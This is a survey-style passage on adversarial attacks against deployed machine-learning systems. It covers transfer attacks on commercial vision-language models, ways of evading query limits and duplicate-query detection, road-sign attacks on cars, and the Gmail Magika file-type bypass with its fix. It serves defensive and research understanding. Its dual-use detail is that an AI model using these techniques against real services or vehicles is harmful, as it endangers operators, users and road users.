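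In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the best direction for the surrogate, so the cosine depends on how closely the surrogate's weights line up with the target's. This takes no queries, but the attacker can't measure the cosine without trying the result on the target.

Using several surrogates helps, because their errors partly cancel. If each surrogate has a cosine of c with the target, and their errors are independent, the average of n surrogates has a cosine of:

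cos θ = c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

Combining five surrogates with a cosine of 0.25 each would give a cosine of 0.5, which halves the perturbation needed. Combining real surrogates helps less, because models trained on similar data tend to share errors. But shared errors help the attacker if the target has them too.

The defended photograph classifier from the first section gives a rough idea of how much less effective an attack is without access to the model's parameters. When Mądry and colleagues prepared their attack using a separately trained copy, it reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 62% as much as the same attack did with full access.

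### Where deep networks depart from this picture

A deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next, sometimes abruptly, whereas the best direction for attacking a linear classifier is the same everywhere. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that two heavily overlapping crops of the same picture can produce nearly perpendicular gradients on a surrogate model. A gradient estimated at one point can therefore become inaccurate as soon as the attacker changes the input. But the attacker can recalculate it at every step and average over many crops, which keeps the part of the gradient that doesn't depend on the exact crop. Leaving out this averaging lowered the success rate of the paper's attack by 11 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's commercial models.

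The attacker also doesn't have to search in every dimension. A pattern built from squares of 8 by 8 pixels has only 2,352 adjustable values in a 224 by 224 colour picture. Testing 1,500 directions among those would capture most of the target's sensitivity to coarse patterns. If that sensitivity is quite high, a query attack could need far fewer queries than the formula suggests. Coarse patterns also seem to transfer well. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies in which restricting perturbations to coarse patterns improved black-box attacks.

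Most importantly, a surrogate's errors are not random. Two networks that both recognise dogs have probably learned some of the same visual features, and an attacker who adds those features to a picture may fool both. A larger perturbation budget therefore lets the attacker add features that many models recognise, as well as move further in a poor direction. The linear formula explains why black-box attacks tend to need larger perturbations, but it is a poor predictor of how much larger they must be for any particular attack.

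### When the surrogate doesn't match the target

An attacker building a surrogate has to choose its training data and architecture, usually without knowing what the target's developers chose. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe running into this problem while trying to test the models of large technology companies. They then measured how much it matters when the surrogate and target differ in dataset source, model architecture or the balance of labels in the training data, the three factors that DUMB stands for.

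They set up three simple tasks: telling cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. They then trained 72 models, covering every combination of task, source, three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) and four levels of class balance, from an even split to a 20/80 split. Within each task, they used every model as the surrogate against every model as the target. With seven optimised attacks and six simple alterations such as blurring, this came to 12,960 tests.

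Architecture mattered most. The optimised attacks did best when surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if their training pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as "almost unsuccessful", even though the limit on the perturbation was loose enough that it could visibly degrade the picture. They adapted existing models to each task instead of training new ones from scratch, so two models with the same architecture had probably started from the same parameters. An attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch might do worse than these same-architecture results suggest.

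The results also varied a lot between tasks. Attacks rarely transferred when the task was to tell bicycles from motorbikes, which the models did almost perfectly. They transferred much better when the task was to tell men from women, where the models made more mistakes to begin with. The best of the seven attacks, and the only one designed specifically to transfer, succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

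When a target model had seen few training examples of a label, it was easy to make it miss that label but very hard to make it report that label when it was absent. This could matter for security products, because spam and malware are often the rarer class in the training data and attackers normally want the filter to miss them.

In about a quarter of the comparisons, a simple alteration beat an optimised attack, mostly when the architectures differed. The most effective simple alteration was a black square over the middle of the picture, which also changed the picture the most. So if nobody will look at the picture, an attacker who knows nothing about the target may sometimes do as well by covering part of it as by computing a perturbation.

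These were toy tasks with two labels each, and the architectures were already old in 2023. Alecci and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models with many labels. Newer results on commercial models are much better for attackers.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models are large language models that also accept pictures. Outsiders don't have the parameters of the leading commercial ones, so researchers use several public image encoders as surrogates. An image encoder is the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can process.

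The usual test is of a targeted attack. Researchers start with a source picture, say of a dog, and a target picture, say of a train. They alter the source picture by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, until the surrogate models represent it much as they represent the target picture. They then ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture. A second language model compares this description with one of the target picture, and the attack succeeds if the two are similar enough.

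Yuan and colleagues used three surrogates and 1,000 pairs of pictures. Their attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning barely changed these rates, probably because the models reason about a picture they have already misread.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates and tested newer models in August 2026. Success ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. Part of the improvement came from averaging over simulated changes in brightness and colour, much as the physical attacks in the last section averaged over changes of view. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, removing this step reduced mean success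 from 85.5% to 67.5%.

*Pushing the Frontier* reports that its attack worked on models released as recently as September 2026, with success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two surrogates of different kinds raised the rates on the GPT models to 73% and 75%. The researchers also attacked an older reasoning model, o3, which sometimes identified suspicious artefacts in a picture but still described what the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates on two Claude versions, 69.2% on 4.6 and 76.5% on 4.7.

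Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), a single perturbation, added to pictures it had not been optimised on, produced the attacker's target 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0.

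#### Perturbation size

These results don't contradict the claim that black-box attacks need larger perturbations. Yuan and colleagues varied the budget and measured average success on commercial models:

| Budget, in brightness levels out of 255 | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 28.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% |
| 32 | 80.0% |

At 4 levels the attack almost never worked. *Pushing the Frontier* reports that every transfer attack it tested on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol was also weak at 4 levels. The panda attack in the first section needed less than 2 levels, but it was a white-box attack on a much older and simpler model and only had to cause an error. Nobody outside the companies can run a white-box attack on GPT-6 Astra, so the true ratio for these models is unknown.

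The results weaken the idea that secret parameters are enough to stop an attack. A change of 16 levels leaves the original picture easy to recognise, and the first section described many attackers who could tolerate much larger changes. Against those attackers, hiding a vision-language model's parameters now provides fairly little protection.

#### How far to trust the success rates

Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. AnyAttack, an older method, succeeded at most 1% of the time on every commercial model tested by Yuan and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, but it reached 28% on GPT-6 Astra and 31% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *Pushing the Frontier*. The newer models may be easier for this method to fool, but differences in how each team ran the attack and judged the answers could also explain the gap. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports success rates of at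 most 20% for its own method on GPT-4o and Gemini with a budget of 16, so a large budget doesn't guarantee a high rate.

The choice of surrogates also matters a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three surrogates with a single one, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini and 23% on Claude. This fits the linear explanation, in which averaging several surrogates brings the attacker closer to the right direction.

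The standard for success is also fairly lenient. *Pushing the Frontier* includes a stricter measure, which counts an attack only if the model's answer matches all the keywords people had assigned to the target picture. On that measure, the success rate drops from 60% to 20% on GPT-6 Astra and from 97% to 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models' answers usually matched the gist of the target picture but missed details. That would be enough to disguise what a photograph shows, but perhaps not to make a model read out a particular number on a forged invoice.

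In the main tests, researchers sent digital files straight to the models and asked for a short description, a task with little at stake. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) goes slightly further and shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models misdescribing altered pictures in their ordinary browser interfaces. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks can survive the normal upload process but not how often they do.

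A service may also clean up pictures before the model receives them, in ways the attacker can't see. Jia and colleagues tested their attack against six kinds of cleaning, again on six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered average success only from 85.5% to 80.3%, while a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. Even the most effective method, a neural network that removes perturbations, left it at 58.7%, although the researchers hadn't adapted the attack to any of these defences.

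### Who can query a deployed model

Anyone can send pictures to a commercial vision-language model and read its answers, but many other systems give outsiders less access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build or run machine learning systems about what third parties could access.

The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, let third parties send inputs and see the outputs but kept the model and its training data private. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access. A further 7.4% accepted inputs but returned no outputs, which rules out an ordinary query attack but leaves transfer attacks possible. Overall, outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

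The white-box attacks that dominate research apply directly to very few of the systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. In 35.3% of cases, third parties had the access that most methods of stealing a model need, and a stolen copy could serve as a surrogate. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) had fine-tuned a model from a third party, which might also give an attacker a good surrogate if the original is public. The access figures cover only third parties, not a company's employees or clients, and about a quarter of respondents left at least one of the access questions blank. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and professional networks, mostly in Europe and North America. They excluded people who only worked with tools like ChatGPT, so the figures describe companies' own models better than products built on a commercial language model.

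In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, run inside an organisation, where outsiders can't query them. They call access to such a model's gradients highly unrealistic, although they assume it in their own experiments as a worst case. They consider blind changes to the traffic, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks on these detectors.

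In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave as a Google researcher, Carlini similarly distinguished content filters from malware detectors. Attackers have limited query access to a content filter and don't know its architecture or how it processes images. They have almost no query access to a malware detector, and they also don't know which features of a file the model receives.

If a closed system began returning outputs, it might be easier to attack than an image classifier. Grosse and colleagues found that real datasets often have fewer features than those used in research. A linear model with 30 features has only 30 weights and perhaps an intercept, so at most 31 well-chosen queries would reveal it completely if it returned exact scores. Withholding outputs may therefore protect such systems more than the difficulty of calculating their parameters does.

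### Query limits and query detection

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a system allowed and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
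| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the published attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems had a limit in that range. Systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

Small improvements in efficiency therefore help attackers less than they seem to. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of respondents' systems. Cutting the number to 100 would add less than 5 percentage points, while cutting it to a handful could add up to another 15.5. A company that lowers its limit from 100,000 queries to 2,000 probably stops few of the known attacks.

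The linear formula predicts a cosine of only about 0.08 for 1,000 directions in a 224 by 224 picture, so a count of 1,000 queries may seem too low. Picture size may be part of the explanation. A 32 by 32 colour picture, a common size in research, has only 3,072 values, so 1,000 directions would give a cosine of 0.57. Published attacks also use better search methods than testing random directions, and they can use fewer queries by making a larger perturbation.

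A company that doesn't want to limit ordinary customers can instead look for suspicious sequences of queries. To estimate a gradient, an attacker sends many versions of nearly the same input, which few honest users do. The company can store a compact record of recent inputs and flag an account that keeps sending near-duplicates, even if no single input looks strange.

Researchers have developed attacks that adapt to this kind of detection. The attacker can make the queries less similar or spread them over time and across several accounts. Less similar queries give a less accurate estimate of the gradient, so the attacker needs more of them, and extra accounts cost money or make the attacker easier to trace. The company can use a stricter detector, but it will flag more honest users, such as a photographer who uploads ten edits of the same picture. Detection therefore seems more likely to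 slow a determined attacker than to stop one.

Query limits and detection do little against a transfer attack, which may need only one query, but they can still stop the attacker from testing pictures in advance. Suppose a transfer attack succeeds on 60% of pictures and the attacker doesn't mind which picture works. If the target answers queries, the attacker can prepare five pictures, try them all and keep one that succeeds. If the five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 99%. An attacker who can't see the target's answers has to use an untested picture, which has a 40% chance of failing.

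## From a fooled model to a failed system

Research on road-sign attacks mostly measures how often they fool the model, usually as the share of video frames in which a detector makes an error. In tests of whole systems, some attacks succeeded much less often and others more often, depending on how the system combines the model's outputs over time and with other checks.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

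Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test on cars that people can buy. They tried three published hiding attacks, which use printed patterns to stop a detector from finding a sign, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks were RP2, Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method extended to detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. All three had worked on models they weren't made for, and FTE had reportedly worked against a commercial car of unnamed make. The researchers couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

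One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tested each pairing against three attacks, each generated separately on two surrogate models, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average for transfer attacks in the original papers was 51.6%.

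Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised speed limit signs under attack. Results in the original papers did not reliably predict which attacks would work. RP2 had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time, but one of its two versions fooled this car on every run. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and failed on all four cars.

The 6.67% and the 51.6% were measured somewhat differently. The original papers mostly averaged over video frames, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They judged an attack successful only if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it. That meant before the car passed a stop sign, or as it passed a speed limit sign, since these cars don't show a new limit until then. So even a successful attack only kept a symbol off the display, and a driver could still see the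 sign through the windscreen.

The tests had other limits. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They also had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. Two of their copies performed about as well as the originals on the models the attacks were designed for, and the third did better, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the failures. Three runs are very few, since an attack that worked 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But bad luck can't explain 84 failures in 84 runs.

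Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate counts every sale by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers showed each stationary car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, then took it away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. The three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

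With this kind of memory, a single good view of the sign is enough. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could store a detection, while an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Suppose an approach consists of m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each segment with probability x. If the segments are independent, then:

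P(hiding succeeds) = x^m

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. An average over frames would score both attacks at 50%.

Real attacks work better at some distances than others, so the general formulas allow a different rate for each distance:

SysHA = Π f_i^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

SysHA is the system-level score for hiding a sign, and SysAA is the score for making a fake one appear. The car can detect the sign over a distance d, which is split into n equal stretches, and f_i is the attack's success rate in stretch i. The car moves at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The exponent divides these chances equally among the stretches. If an attacker could hide and fake signs equally well at every distance, SysHA would never be higher than SysAA, because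 hiding has to succeed at every chance and faking has to succeed only once.

Judging by the formulas, driving at 5 mph also made the test harder for the attacker. If a car detects signs from 30 metres and needs a second to store one, it gets about 13 chances to store a sign at 5 mph but about two at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate per second would then hide the sign on about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore have done better at ordinary traffic speeds.

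Wang, Xie and colleagues used the hiding formula to rescore the white-box versions of the three attacks on the detectors they were designed for. They printed the patterns and measured success outdoors in six 5-metre stretches.

| Attack | Average over frames | Lowest rate in any stretch | System-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

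They knew that one second is enough for a car to store a sign, but not exactly how long it needs, so they averaged the scores over storage times (t) from 0.05 to 1 second. They also averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The storage time strongly affects the score. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a score of about 15% if the car needs a full second and about 2% if it needs half a second.

Rescoring also changed which attack looked more dangerous. Averaged over frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack, but at the system level, hiding scored 45.1% and appearing 87.6%. On six detectors that the attacks weren't made for, hiding scored 12.4% and appearing 64.2%. Better engineering may add little to an appearing attack. One design that makes a fake sign work at more distances raised RP2's average from under 70% of frames to over 80%,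 but its system-level score rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

An attack that makes the car mistake one sign for another is harder to analyse. If the car keeps the first sign it stores, the attack has to work at long range. If a later detection replaces the first, the attack has to keep producing the false speed limit until the car is close. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't test which happens.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six versions of the stop sign attack, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. With only four cars, nobody can say how much of the resistance came from memory and how much from detectors that were hard to attack without knowing their parameters.

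#### Are the segments independent?

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the outcomes in different segments are independent, which is doubtful because the print, the light and the car stay the same throughout an approach. A detector that misses the sign at 20 metres may well be more likely to miss it at 15.

If successes tend to occur together, the product understates the chance of hiding and overstates the chance of appearing. In the extreme case, the attack works either in every segment or in none. With x = 0.5, hiding and appearing would then each succeed 50% of the time, rather than 3.1% and 96.9%.

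Even with perfect correlation, an attack can't succeed in every stretch more often than it succeeds in its worst one. That limits RP2 to 10.0%, while SIB could rise from 45.1% to 56.6% at most. FTE's score of 5.2% is already above its worst rate of 3.1% because, when the car needs more than one measured stretch to store a sign, the calculation first averages the rates in those stretches, which hides some of the weakness in the worst one. Whatever the correlation, RP2 and FTE look like poor ways to hide a sign from a car with this memory, even for an attacker who knows the detector's parameters.

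The ceiling depends on treating the share of missed frames as the attack's chance of success over a stretch of frames. If a car stores a sign only after several detections in a row, a pattern that hides the sign in every other frame might succeed far more than half the time.

The evidence on correlation is mixed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, which draws on tests of deployed systems at Microsoft, reports that physical attacks on video come close to the attacker's goal in some frames and lose their effect in others. This inconsistency makes long unbroken runs of success less likely, and the paper suggests using it to detect attacks.

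The commercial cars, however, behaved consistently. On the six unfamiliar detectors, the three attacks had an average system-level score of 12.6%. If every combination of car and pattern had that chance of success on each run, about a third of the combinations should have produced mixed results over three runs, but none did. A given pattern seems to either consistently work or consistently fail on a given car, at least in similar conditions. RP2's results suggest the same, since it scored 14.5% on the unfamiliar detectors and only 6.6% on the one it was made for. Its average success at each distance was too low to produce 14.5%, so it presumably hid the sign from a few detectors at nearly every distance and rarely from the others.

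The overall rate of 6.67% is therefore a bad estimate of the risk to any particular car. An attacker who could rent a car of the same model and test several patterns in advance would have a much better idea of what to expect.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) simulated the next step, how the car responds to a sign, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, an earlier study by much of the same team. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign within each range of distances. They then fed these rates into a driving simulator, with route planning from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

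The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The simulated car never crossed the stop line, even though the most successful attack had made the detector it was paired with miss 71.2% of signs on average.

The attacks mostly worked at the wrong distances. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so the attacker has to hide the sign until the car is less than 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the sign under the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames, which was more than enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

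The 71.2% figure for RP2 also overstated the attack's effect. It included distances beyond 20 metres, where the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either, much like the distant signs in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. RP2 made a real difference only within the last 10 metres, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. An average over frames counts signs that the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the attack. The product in the SysHA formula doesn't have this problem, since a stretch where the detector misses everything multiplies the score by one.

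#### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks. First, they weighted the sign sizes used to develop the attack by how often a car's camera would see each one. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car moving at steady speed records many frames in which the sign is small and only a few in which it is large. The number of frames at each width s falls as 1/s². Earlier attacks had given all widths in their range equal weight, which wasted effort on close views. Second, they restricted the attack to distances at which the car could still stop, since hiding a sign after that achieves nothing.

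Together, these changes raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by about 70 percentage points on average, while each change alone raised it by less than 30. The detector's error rate rose much less. FTE's average success against YOLO v5 rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but at 35 mph the car went from never running the stop sign to always running it. At 25 mph, where the attack has to keep working until the car is much closer, the car ran the sign in only 10% of runs, and only after a further adjustment.

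Such jumps are possible because trackers use thresholds. Apollo's settings, for example, create a track after four consecutive detections and delete it after six consecutive misses. If the detector has a 60% chance of missing an object in each frame, independently of the other frames, it misses the object in six given frames in a row about 5% of the time. If the chance is 95%, this rises to about 74%. Attackers who want the whole system to fail may therefore gain a lot from modestly raising the miss rate at the right distance.

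The zeros may somewhat understate how well the original attacks work. The simulator dropped each detection at random, independently of the previous frame. If real detectors tend to miss a sign several times in a row, long runs of misses would be more common than in the simulation. The result also depended on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 mph, averaged over six combinations of tracker and braking strength, the original FTE attack made the car run the sign 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack.

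Published attacks on objects other than stop signs can also do harm without any redesign. A published T-shirt pattern, meant to hide its wearer from a detector, led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Redesigning the pattern raised this to about 82%. The finding that published attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore applies only to stop signs under one set of assumptions. All of these patterns were also white-box attacks on public detectors, and the results from commercial cars show how much less effective attacks can be when the attacker doesn't have the model's parameters.

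The team's two studies also define success differently, so the same attack could succeed under one definition and fail under the other. The redesigned FTE pattern never hid the sign from YOLO v5 from 5 to 10 metres away. A car with memory would detect the sign at that distance and display it before passing, so the attack would count as a failure in the commercial tests. But a car doing 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, so it would still run the sign, and the attack would count as a success in the other study.

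#### Driving studies since 2025

Recent work increasingly uses closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its camera sees next. These tests are especially useful when a single network turns camera images into driving decisions, because such a system may not produce a separate list of detected signs to check.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two such models, which also reason about the scene, and compared how often the car had incidents with and without the attack. Alpamayo1 clearly drove less safely under attack, while Alpamayo1.5 was less affected. Some kinds of incident became less frequent under attack, apparently because one failure can mask or replace another. Alpamayo1.5 also left the road often without an attack. An error in the planned path is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own, and so is a count of accidents under attack without a comparison to normal driving.

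Researchers also differ on what they count as a successful attack. *AD²* (2026) counts collisions, red lights and stop signs that the car runs, and cases where it strays more than 30 metres from its route. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies an attacker who wants the car to follow a route of the attacker's choosing. It uses a simulator and a small model car to measure how closely the car follows that route and whether its driving still looks normal. This goal is much harder than causing a crash, which might take only a brief error at a bad moment, because the attacker must control the car for the whole trip.

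### Facebook's four layers

Cars combine the outputs of one model over time. Online services often combine many different checks, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an employee of Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook deals with somebody who wants to spread spam, such as a pornographic picture with a link. Its defences have four layers:

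1. Automation: whether the action comes from a script or a bot. This layer blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.
2. Access: whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, or is fake or stolen.
3. Activity: whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's, judging by how fast it acts, what mix of things it does and how it interacts with other people.
4. Application: whether the content itself breaks the rules. The picture and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are here.

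A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them. If a spammer changes a few pixels and the post still disappears, the classifier may have flagged the picture again, or the account may have been posting too quickly. This is a serious problem for a query attack, because once another layer blocks the account, the attacker can't learn anything more about the picture from the system's responses.

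Other features add to the attacker's uncertainty. Each layer can mix machine learning with fixed rules. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed to post less often. A separate step then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Two identical posts can therefore get different responses for reasons the attacker doesn't control.

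The protection these layers give depends on the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the layers from experience and give no figures for how much each one stops. The first three target people who act in bulk or through fake accounts. Someone who uses a surrogate model to prepare a picture and posts it once, from a genuine account with a normal history, would probably face only the fourth.

### When another component makes things worse

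Extra components can also create new weaknesses. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports attacks on Microsoft's systems by researchers who had full access to them. The flaw was often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, for instance, the models after it had to process data they weren't designed for. Making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed this. Although the researchers knew every component and all the parameters, they seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the paper recommends that a system stop answering after several bad inputs.

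Gmail is the clearest published case of one weak component exposing a larger system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools that identify the type is a neural network called Magika. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

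The attacker then doesn't have to fool the best scanner. Google had added Magika because it identified file types more accurately than the previous rules and allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners. But these gains were measured on ordinary files, and Magika's developers had never claimed that it could withstand attacks.

Google had also published the Magika parameters that Gmail was using, so outsiders could run a white-box attack on a commercial product, which is rarely possible. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Nasr and colleagues changed bytes that could vary without breaking the file, such as those in comments. With 13 bytes changed, they fooled Magika at least 90% of the time on each of the seven common file types they tested, and with more changes they always succeeded.

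Those rates are for Magika, and the evidence for Gmail as a whole is a single PDF. The researchers chose a malicious file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. They also had to send it without its usual extension, because some of Gmail's other ways of identifying files use the extension. Gmail delivered it to a second account that the researchers controlled. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but many people might hesitate to open a file with no extension, or be unable to. The experiment proves that an attack on the whole system was possible, but it doesn't show how often one would have worked.

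#### The fix

The simplest defence was to stop using the published parameters. When Nasr and colleagues retrained the same network from a different random starting point, an attack that changed 10 bytes and was prepared on one surrogate fooled the retrained network 35% of the time. An attacker could recover most of the lost success by training more surrogates, as with image models. Changing which parts of the file the network reads also made the attack harder, but enough surrogates brought success back above 90%.

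Training the network on attacked files helped against small changes but lowered its accuracy on normal files, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes and to below 90% when they changed 15. A service that handles billions of emails can't easily accept such a loss of accuracy.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally repeats its scrambling many times. A single round leaves enough of the pattern for the network to learn file types, but an attacker without the key can't build a close copy of the network. In the test, an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys fooled the defended version only 20% of the time with 50 bytes changed. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The network still outputs a file type, so the scanners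 after it presumably didn't have to change. At Microsoft, by contrast, other components often depended on exactly how a model's outputs were distributed, which delayed security updates.

Comparing 90% success with 13 bytes to 20% success with 50 bytes makes the fix look slightly better than it is, because the first attacker had the real parameters and the second had only surrogate models. Somebody who stole the new parameters and the key could still succeed. An attacker who sends files directly to the defended system and learns from its answers also does better than one who relies on surrogates.

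The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort. People can see when too much of a photograph has changed, but nobody looks at the bytes in a PDF comment. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 such changes in a file's first 2,048 bytes, though Magika reads only a 512-byte slice of them. Nasr and colleagues also found that changing many bytes at random could sometimes fool even the defended network.

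## When an attack is worth making

An attacker who has found a way through a whole system will still leave it alone if the attack costs more than it earns, or if something simpler would earn more. The expected net gain from using an attack n times is:

n(pG − c − qL) − F

Here p is the chance that one use of the attack achieves the attacker's goal, and G is what that success is worth to the attacker. The marginal cost c is the cost of each further use, such as printing another sticker or opening another account. The fixed cost F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, which might include training surrogate models or renting a car for tests. On any one use, the attacker gets caught with probability q and then loses L.

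The attacker incentive is this net gain compared with the net gain from the attacker's best alternative. The alternative is often a substitute attack, which reaches the same goal without an optimised adversarial example. A rational attacker makes an adversarial attack only if its net gain is positive and larger than that of the best substitute. G doesn't have to be money, but an attacker who wants revenge or publicity still has to decide how much that is worth.

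### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, and qL is zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Adversarial attack | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost F | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Marginal cost c | $10 | $5 |
| Chance of success p | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain from a success G | $200 | $200 |
| Average profit per use, before the fixed cost | $50 | $15 |
| Uses needed to break even | 1,000 | 67 |

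After 1,000 uses, the adversarial attack has only just earned back its development cost, while the substitute has made a profit of $14,000. The profits are equal, at $20,000, after 1,400 uses. Between those points the adversarial attack is profitable, but the substitute is still the better choice. For example, an attacker who planned 1,200 uses would make $10,000 from the adversarial attack and $17,000 from the substitute.

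The general formula for the crossover, with subscripts a for the adversarial attack and s for the substitute, is:

n = (F_a − F_s) / [(p_a − p_s)G − (c_a − c_s)]

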